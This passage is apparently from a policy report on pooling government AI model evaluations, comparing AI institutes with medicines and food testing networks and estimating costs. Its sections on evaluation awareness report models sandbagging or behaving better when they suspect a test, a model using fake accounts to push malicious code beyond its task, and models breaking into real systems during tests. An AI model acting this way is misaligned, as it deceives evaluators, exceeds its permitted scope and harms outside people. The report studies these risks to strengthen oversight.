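### Agreed practices and open questions

The network has put more of its recent work into guidance. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out (UK AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute). Evaluators should:

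- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in normal use
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give the uncertainty and make tests realistic
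- consider different languages and cultures

The choice between measuring best and normal performance addresses the gap between the American and British scores in the 2024 reading test. The American score was closer to the model's best, while the British score came from basic instructions. Either could be the right figure for a particular decision, provided everyone knows which one they are using.

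In July 2026 the network completed its first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside organisations that evaluate models. The guidance covers setting objectives, making results comparable, elicitation, and running and debugging tests, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is closer to the medicines network's guidelines on good laboratory work than to a monograph.

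The February statement also left five questions open, and members have since published papers on three of them:

| Question | Member that wrote on it | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not only models? | Singapore | Build realistic tests, and examine how the system reached its result |
| What information should they share? | Canada | Be as open as possible, but withhold dangerous details |
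| What should they do first when resources are short? | France | Ask which decision the test will inform, and start with light tests |

The other two are how flexible report templates should be and whether evaluations should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm.

The question about sharing information matters most for pooling. Medicines laboratories can publish a test for a carcinogen without making the carcinogen more dangerous. An AI evaluator who publishes questions about biological weapons might help someone misuse a model, and developers might train later models on the questions, which would spoil the test. But an institute that keeps its questions secret gives other countries less reason to trust its results.

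### Access before release

The joint exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a company could release a model. Testing before release has depended on arrangements between companies and individual institutes. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release.

The US and UK institutes also tested an Anthropic model together that year. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) counted this among the first real signs of collaboration but noted that the UK seemed to be moving away from making such tests compulsory.

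Voluntary access lets governments start without waiting for a law, and a company that wants the test to succeed may explain its model more freely than one ordered to cooperate. But the company can decide which model to offer, when and for how long. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might cause them to lose future access.

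Under a purely voluntary agreement, a company can release its model whatever the institute finds, whereas a vaccine maker may have to wait for a certificate. An agreement with one institute gives the others no right to see the model or the results, so institutes that wanted to pool their testing would need the company's consent to share them.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU can evaluate AI models without the developer's consent. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, for all 27 member states. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the office can evaluate a model if the information the company provides is not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole.

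The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Because one office evaluates these models for every EU country, much of the need for mutual recognition within the EU disappears.

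The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* left the power to evaluate models unchanged but gave the AI Office more control over products built on them. The office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to step in, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

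The regulation also introduces official testing before sale for a narrow group of systems, the high-risk ones that need an outside assessment and that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office is responsible for these assessments, but the Commission must give the work to notified bodies, organisations that governments have designated to check products. The company pays the notified body directly but, unlike a vaccine manufacturer, does not choose it.

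Few systems will go through this process at first. Among the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may currently need an outside assessment, and the rules for them apply from December 2027. The assessment covers the finished system and does not replace an evaluation of the general-purpose model it is built on.

For national authorities, the more useful provision may be an older one. The European Commission's *Article 84* gives the text of a duty to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". Its purpose is to reinforce the member states' own capacities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152*. The article borrows its list of tasks from Article 21(6) of Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on checking products that are already on sale:

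1. Test products when national authorities or the Commission ask.
2. Give independent technical or scientific advice.
3. Develop new techniques and methods of analysis.

A testing support structure would give a country with few AI specialists somewhere to send a suspicious system. But its list of tasks leaves out much of what makes the food network work. Unlike an EU reference laboratory, it has no duty to train national testers or compare their results, so it could become a good central laboratory without improving national testing. Article 84 also sets no deadline for designating such a structure, and the 2026 regulation did not add one.

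### What is missing

None of the network's eight agreed practices requires a member to accept another's result. If Singapore's institute found a serious weakness in a model, Canada's institute could use the finding, repeat the test or ignore it. The medicines laboratories, by contrast, had a legal duty to accept one another's results before they knew whether they could trust one another. AI institutes have begun to compare their methods with no such duty, which may explain why they could go so long without publishing another exercise.

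The agreed practices don't provide for audits of the institutes either. The nearest equivalent was the 2024 exercise, when three teams read each other's code and found the cause of Singapore's low score. This was useful, but it checked only one test on one occasion, so other governments can't use it to judge whether any of the three would get a reliable result on a different test today. The other seven members did not take part.

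The institutes have started to specialise, but only informally. Singapore has led the work on languages and the UK the work on hacking, while other members have mostly translated, reviewed answers and analysed results. No institute has a standing duty to maintain a particular skill. Some expertise also comes from outside the institutes. For the third exercise, Australia used researchers from a university, research institutes and private firms, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

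This division of work gives some members little practice at running a test. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The published documents don't show whether the two countries chose these roles or lacked the means to do more. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

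## Where an AI model differs from a medicine batch or a food sample

Portugal can accept an Austrian certificate for a vaccine because the two countries agree on what the vaccine must contain, and because a vaccine doesn't behave differently when tested. AI institutes would need similar conditions before they could rely on each other's results. Several are missing today, although an AI model meets at least one of them better than a vaccine does.

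### A limit to test against

The Pharmacopoeia fixed the limit for amoxicillin powder in advance, so a powder that contains less than 95.0% of the drug fails. AI has few such limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better.

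Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester feeds it a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next:

loss = −(average of ln probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). By the formula, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

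The measure would suit a laboratory well because it doesn't depend on the tester's skill with prompts. Anyone with the same model and text should get almost exactly the same number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. A company can change the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

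Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback:

| Model | Loss (approximate) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index.

The index is Anthropic's own, but an outside estimate points the same way. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied 19 downloadable reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a different index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best models of this kind. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that the same holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at best halve the pace of progress, which would still be a large effect for one number.

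The companies' scores aren't comparable yet, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Models also split text into pieces of different lengths, which is one of several differences Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 per four-character piece and another has a loss of 1.2 per five-character piece. The second looks worse but predicts text slightly better, with a loss of 0.24 per character instead of 0.25. Public laboratories could make the scores comparable by scoring every model per character on the same hidden text, which would serve the same purpose as a Pharmacopoeia reference standard.

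They could not so easily stop a company from making its score worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may still be very capable.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until those questions are answered, perplexity can be measured but cannot serve as a specification.

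A network might not have to wait for a common limit, because some AI companies already set their own thresholds, much as a medicine's specification starts as the manufacturer's own proposal. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about risk, has tried checking one of these thresholds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A chemist who measures 92% against a limit of 95% can say definitely whether a medicine passes. Company thresholds will have to become much more exact before one country can accept another's finding on whether a model has crossed them.

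### The same file, but a changing product

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and confirm the copy by comparing short digital fingerprints of the two files. A test of one copy therefore applies to every copy, whereas vials within a single vaccine batch can differ. The file also doesn't expire or run out, so another institute could repeat the test years later.

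The customer, however, uses more than the weights. A company adds standing instructions, tools and filters that block dangerous requests, and it can change any of these without changing the weights. When UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such a test is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but it doesn't show another government what an ordinary customer could get from the product. Institutes also test pre-release snapshots, and the company may keep training the model afterwards.

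Medicines change too, as valsartan did when its manufacturer adopted a new process. Regulators therefore tie each result to a batch and each authorisation to a described process. An AI institute could similarly name the exact weights, instructions and safeguards it tested. In an early account of its approach, UK AISI described testing models before and after release, and suggested that it would be better to test them at intervals throughout their life. This would handle most changes by the company, but not a user finding a better way to prompt the same weights.

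### What a low score means

A chemist's mistake can make a result too high or too low, but poor elicitation nearly always makes it too low, because the tester has failed to bring out an ability that the model has. Britain's basic instructions had this effect in the reading test of the 2024 joint exercise. The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

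This changes how institutes should combine their results. The average is usually the best estimate when several laboratories measure the same powder, but when several institutes test a model for a dangerous ability, the highest sound score is usually closer to the truth than the average. If a British team gets a model to complete a dangerous task and records how, a French team's failure on the same task is evidence of a weakness in the French team's methods.

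The case for a single shared method is weaker for AI models than for medicines. Medicines laboratories want identical methods so that their results agree, but a network of AI institutes needs some members to try different methods, because any one method may fail to bring out an ability. Suppose each of three institutes has a 40% chance of finding an approach that works. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If all three run the same script, it stays at 40%.

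A country can therefore accept a finding that a model *can* do something much more readily than a finding that it can't. A negative finding's reliability depends on how hard the testers tried, so the institute would have to report how long its staff worked, which tools they gave the model and how many attempts they allowed.

Biological tests are noisy too, and medicines laboratories often disagree about the potency of influenza vaccine, so AI results are not uniquely unreliable. AI institutes can also share their methods more fully than biologists, who cannot send a colleague manual skills such as pipetting. An institute can send another its complete code and every answer the model gave.

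### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a tablet, an AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes how a model might use this ability to deliberately underperform on tests of ability, known as sandbagging, or to present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

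Suppose an institute runs 500 such tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If every run counts equally, the institute can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/500)). But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and may have behaved better because of it, those 480 runs only show how it behaves when it suspects a test. The other 20 runs can only rule out, with the same confidence, a misbehaviour rate above 14% when it suspects nothing.

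The calculation is pessimistic, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it. A model might also have the same suspicion in ordinary use, in which case the tests would be more representative than they seem. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model considers this possibility when working for real customers. But a model could also recognise a test without showing it, and then even the 20 runs would be suspect.

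*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. When asked to, models could distinguish such tests from real use. In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, but UK AISI said it could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected their behaviour.

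Two testers can agree on how AI models behaved but disagree about why. In nine of 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking test, Mythos 5 went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. A network of laboratories could repeat the test many times without settling which explanation is right.

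The incident also shows that an AI model under test can do harm outside the laboratory. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. These precautions seem necessary, but a model may find it easier to recognise a more closed environment as a test.

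Testers have some ways to respond:

- *Reading the model's reasoning.* Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several have speculated there about being in a test. But companies give evaluators this text voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) points out, and UK AISI finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.
- *Looking inside the model.* Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found a signal of test awareness in the numbers a model computes while it reads. A simple formula can pick it out, even if the model writes nothing about a test.
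- *Turning the awareness down.* Researchers can suppress such a signal and run the test again. Notes on an Anthropic system card, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, describe an experiment in which this made a model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The model still misbehaved less than two older ones did without any suppression.

The last experiment is encouraging because it gives a rough estimate of the problem's size. But the second and third methods require access to the model's internals, which an institute usually cannot get without the company's cooperation.

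Older kinds of testing have faced a similar problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares it to the case of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Dishonest beef traders also had warning of the 2014 horsemeat tests. In these cases people did the adapting, and an inspector could get around them by measuring cars on the road or arriving unannounced. An AI model may itself adapt when it recognises a test, so testers have to make every test convincing in every detail.

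Evaluation awareness is also a smaller problem for some tests than for others. It mainly undermines reassuring results, because a model may perform below its ability but can't complete a difficult hacking task without the necessary skill.

### Tests that wear out

The European Pharmacopoeia publishes its tests, and this does not change the strength of the amoxicillin powder being tested. If an institute publishes the questions in an AI test, they may end up in the text that companies use to train later models. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of 200 problems without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 60. It will answer those 60 correctly, along with half of the other 140, and score 65% instead of 50%.

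For a test of dangerous ability, such a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. A leaked test of good behaviour is worse, because the model may learn to answer those questions correctly without becoming any safer, and may also learn to recognise the test.

Food testing also shows the risk of making test methods public. In 2008, Chinese producers were caught adding melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk. Everyone in the trade knew that the usual protein test measured nitrogen, so adding melamine made the milk appear to contain more protein.

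Testers can limit leaks by keeping the questions secret. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training, but it has only a small amount of this code, and outsiders can't check the result. Ivanov used text written after the models' training data ended. Anyone can do this, but they have to collect new text for each generation of models.

A network could also publish its methods but keep its questions secret, much as the organisers of the rye test did with the pesticides in their grain. Other institutes could then judge the methods, and a few trusted ones could check the questions in confidence. But when an institute runs a secret test on a company's computers, the company may be able to see every question. Each use therefore risks exposing the questions, so the network would need to keep writing new tests.

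### Who controls the model and the evidence

An inspector can take a medicine from a pharmacy shelf without the manufacturer's consent. AI institutes can also buy access to a released model, and they can download some models. But companies use their newest models internally before selling them, and UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. Institutes cannot buy or download a model at that stage.

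METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives some idea of what the public cannot see. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

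The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that relied on the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and, to its credit, did neither, but a review on those terms still depends on the company's goodwill.

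METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That right is a useful safeguard, but another institute still has to trust METR's conclusion, and METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

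Medicines laboratories also depend on manufacturers and keep some of their results confidential. But members of their network can ask each other for the technical details of a failed batch, while an AI evaluator may have promised a company not to share the equivalent details about its model with anyone.

Even confidential access can lead a developer to find incidents it had missed. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It found a fourth only while preparing records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

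Access for outside evaluators is also improving. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The EU can now demand access by law. Access matters because a product can pass its specification while the clue to a hazard is in the company's files, as happened with valsartan.

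### How AI compares on each condition

| Condition | Medicines and food | AI models | Main reason for the AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed specification | Met for most products | Unmet | Companies set their own thresholds, and the perplexity proposal names no limit |
| Stable sample | Partly met | Partly met | Weights copy exactly, but instructions and safeguards change |
| Repeatable result | Partly met | Partly met | Institutes can share code, but scores depend on elicitation |
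| Object that does not react to the test | Met, though sellers adapt | Unmet for tests of good behaviour | Models often suspect a test |
| Public methods that stay valid | Mostly met | Partly met | Methods can be public if the questions stay secret |
| Independent sampling | Met | Partly met | Institutes can buy released models but not internal ones |
| Full disclosure to other testers | Partly met | Unmet in most cases | Companies can withhold evidence even when a reviewer has seen it |

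## Designing a pooled AI testing network and estimating its capacity

Governments that pooled AI testing today would start with ten institutes of very unequal size. The British and American ones have published the most about their resources:

| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (roughly $85 million) | $10 million, plus half of a two-year $10 million loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total |
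| Computing | Priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion | No figure |
| Possible growth | £120 million more | $20 million a year under a bill in Congress |

The British figures come from UK AISI and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't state the period covered by the extra £120 million. Spread over four years, the money would raise the institute's annual funding by 45%. If it were all spent in one year, it would nearly triple that year's funding. The US centre, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports its $10 million allocation. The loan, the bill and the staff comparison come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Comparable figures for the other eight members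 are hard to find, so any total for the network would be a guess.

Outsiders know even less about the companies' own testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the details of how companies evaluate and safeguard their systems remain largely opaque. One clue is that Anthropic had about 141,000 records of hacking tests to search in 2026.

### What a serious evaluation costs

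Running the model can be cheap. According to the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts at hacking tasks, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, a test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost around $10,000.

Harder tasks need far more computing. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an AI agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. At the same prices, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200, and a thousand such attempts would cost up to $1.2 million. An institute that sets a lower token limit saves money but may fail to detect an ability. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million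 tokens.

Repeating tests makes them more expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine sets of tasks once. Eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Companies, academics, auditors and journalists also each pay for much the same tests because they rarely share their full records, according to the article. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has stayed level or risen, even though a given level of AI performance has become much cheaper.

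People usually cost more than computing. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. It estimates that a fully equipped US centre would need $84 million a year, including about $5.7 million for computing. Some tests also need expensive material. A realistic hacking test might require an unpublished software flaw, and the head of one testing firm told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

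### A hypothetical network: 480 tests or 96

Suppose ten institutes want results on six major model releases a year in eight risk areas, such as hacking and biological weapons. If each institute tests everything itself, they run 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 tests a year. If two institutes cover each area on behalf of all ten, they run 2 × 6 × 8 = 96, which is 80% fewer.

Assume that a test takes half a year of one specialist's time ($175,000) and $25,000 of computing. The separate tests would cost $96 million a year and the pooled ones $19.2 million. But pooling has costs of its own, and the amounts below are only assumptions:

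| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 96 at $200,000 each | $19.20 million |
| Coordination | A secretariat of five and a liaison officer in each institute | $5.25 million |
| Reading other institutes' reports | Two working days per report | $2.75 million |
| Audits and blind comparisons | Three specialists | $1.05 million |
| Security clearance and secure rooms | A lump sum | $2.00 million |
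| Total | | $30.25 million |

The saving falls to about 68%. The time spent reading reports is easy to overlook. Nine other institutes read each of the 96 reports, which makes 864 readings and keeps about eight people busy all year. A network could reduce this work by having members read only summaries, but then fewer people would notice a weak test.

Some governments may refuse to rely on anyone else in the most sensitive areas. If all ten members do their own tests in two of the eight areas, the total rises to 192 tests and the saving drops to just under half.

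In other areas, only one member may have the classified knowledge or the laboratory needed to run a test. If that is true of two areas, the network runs 84 tests instead of 96. The saving looks bigger, but nobody else can check the results in those areas. A planner who judged the network by its saving alone would prefer this weaker version.

The 480 tests are also an unrealistic starting point, because most of the institutes could not run 48 tests a year. Some have no published record of running a model in the joint exercises. Pooling would give them results they don't have today, but it would save little money.

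### Could this network match the companies?

The network could not match AI developers' volume. If each test involved 1,000 attempts, the 96 tests would produce 96,000 attempts a year across all eight areas. Anthropic alone had more records than that for hacking, though those records may cover more than one year.

Matching the range of tests looks more achievable. The pooled programme would cost a little over a third of the British institute's current budget and need about 74 full-time specialists, fewer than that institute already employs. But this estimate allows no time for writing new tests, and the $25,000 for computing would not pay for many week-long tasks. Running a thousand billion-token attempts in every test would cost between $19 million and $115 million a year. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests, in what it calls a rough estimate, that a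 large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US may need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing.

Checking a chosen claim in time depends more on access than on staff. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with a usage limit. A test of a thousand attempts at 50 million tokens each uses 50 billion tokens. At 10 million tokens a minute, one tester can finish it in three and a half days, but five testers who share the connection and each run the same test need more than 17. Pooling helps because the five can divide the tasks and share the results. A modest network could probably check important claims before a release if companies gave it enough time and access.

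### Who leads, and how many institutes test

A network of equals is less exposed to one government's cuts, while a reference laboratory can settle methods faster. Because AI institutes are so unequal, it seems best to have one institute lead each risk area and to spread the leads across countries. Singapore already leads informally on languages, and the UK on hacking.

The lead institute should compare members' results, train the smaller members and decide how all members record their tests. It should let members choose how to bring out a model's abilities.

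Having a second institute repeat every test doubles the work but makes it less likely that a dangerous ability is missed. If one institute has a 40% chance of finding an ability that is present, two working independently have a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one finds it. The second test is most useful when the first finds nothing, so the network could repeat only those tests. If the first institute found a dangerous ability in a third of its 48 tests, the second would run only 32, for a total of 80 instead of 96.

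### When to test, who chooses the tester and who pays

Testing before release can keep a dangerous model from the public. This is especially valuable if the company plans to let anyone download the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But a certificate needs a law behind it and a clear limit to test against. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to the US Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No laboratory can measure such a risk directly. Someone would have to turn the test results into a forecast,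 and institutes that agreed on the results might still disagree on the forecast.

Sampling models after release does not delay their launch. Testers can also open ordinary accounts without telling the company, so they see the same product as a customer. But neither method covers models that a company uses only internally. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model with bad aims can already do harm during training or the company's own tests.

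The network should therefore start testing during development, in parallel with the company. It should reserve certificates for the few areas where a mistake would be irreversible and use unannounced sampling for the rest.

Vaccine manufacturers choose their own laboratory, but a common list of tests limits what they can gain from the choice. This arrangement would be riskier for AI, because an institute could run every test on the list and still make too little effort to bring out the model's abilities. The secretariat should assign testers and rotate them every few years, although each new team will need time to learn the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. As long as access is voluntary, a company can refuse its assigned tester, so the network should at least publish refusals.

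Stein and colleagues favour a mix of public money and industry fees. In the hypothetical network, a fee that covered all costs would be about $5 million per release. Charging only the companies that submitted a model would give them a reason not to submit one. It would be better to charge every large developer and put the money in a common fund, so that no institute depended on a particular company. Public budgets could then pay for the permanent teams, including those whose tests nobody needs in most years.

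### What members owe each other

A legal duty to recognise each other's results would prevent the most duplication, but AI institutes have not yet shown that their results justify such a duty. The network could begin with a duty that covers only positive findings. If one institute documented that a model could do something dangerous, the others would have to accept the finding and explain publicly if they took no action. If an institute found no dangerous capability, the others could rely on that finding or repeat the test.

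Members also need a way to rely on tests whose questions are secret. The institute that wrote the questions could run the test for everyone, but the network would then depend on that institute alone. Giving a second institute a copy would let it check the results independently, with a small added risk that the questions leak.

The US is trying both secret and published tests. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that grades models on data it provides exclusively, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Published tests are good for training new staff and comparing institutes, but a government should base an important decision on questions the model is unlikely to have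 seen.

An institute could detect leaks by writing two equally difficult sets of 200 questions and keeping one unused. If a new model scored 70% on the used set and 50% on the unused one, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Members should also agree in advance on when to call a surge, in which they put other work aside to investigate one problem. Possible triggers are a serious incident, a newly demonstrated ability to cause mass harm, or the unexpected release of a powerful model's weights. Testing can also cause an emergency, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test.

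A surge would be small unless the larger members contributed most of the staff. If each of the ten institutes lent two specialists for a month, that would be 20 person-months, enough for about three of the tests in the hypothetical network. IFP lists ways the US centre could get help quickly, including borrowing staff from other agencies and using a Commerce Department fund for one-off needs. It warns that borrowed staff and income from selling tests to other agencies would not be enough to run even a limited centre.

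Any of these arrangements could fail without anyone noticing for years, so the network should know what to watch for:

| Choice | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|
| A lead institute for each area | Other members stop running their own tests in that area |
| Two testers | They always agree because they copy each other's methods |
| Certificates before release | Companies release models before the tests are finished |
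| Sampling after release | Institutes keep testing the same few popular products |
| Assigning testers | Institutes that find the fewest problems get the most work |
| Fees and budgets | Members drop expensive, rarely used tests first |
| Recognising results | Members repeat most tests anyway, or accept reports that nobody has read |
| Secret tests | Models do much better on old questions than on equally difficult new ones |
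| Surges | Members call one every few months because routine testing is too small |

### Secrecy and rivalry between states

Medicines laboratories mostly avoid this problem because a finding that a blood pressure tablet contains NDMA has no military use. But a report that a model can break into a power company's network is both a safety warning and military intelligence, and a government may want to use that ability before telling anyone else. The country where the model was developed may also want to protect a company important to its economy.

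The United States shows how quickly a member can stop publishing results. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

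A member that cannot publish may still share results privately, and the British and American institutes have agreed to exchange research and test models together. But the administration also placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Controls like these could prevent foreign institutes from testing a model at all. Most of the leading companies are American, so a decision by the American government could leave the other nine members with little to test.

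The network could reduce this risk by agreeing on a short statement that every member must share. In it, the institute would name the model and the risk area, report whether it found the ability, and describe how hard it tried to find it. Only people with security clearance would see the details. Members should issue these statements on fixed dates, because if they normally published good news quickly, a delay would reveal that they had found something.

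Rival states are harder to include. China is not a member, and the US says it takes part in the network partly to counter authoritarian influence. Members can download and test many Chinese models without permission, but the Chinese government has little reason to accept the findings of a group that excludes it. The medicines network could continue after suspending its Russian and Belarusian laboratories because it did not need their permission to test medicines sold elsewhere.

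### Private auditors, one large institute or evaluators inside companies

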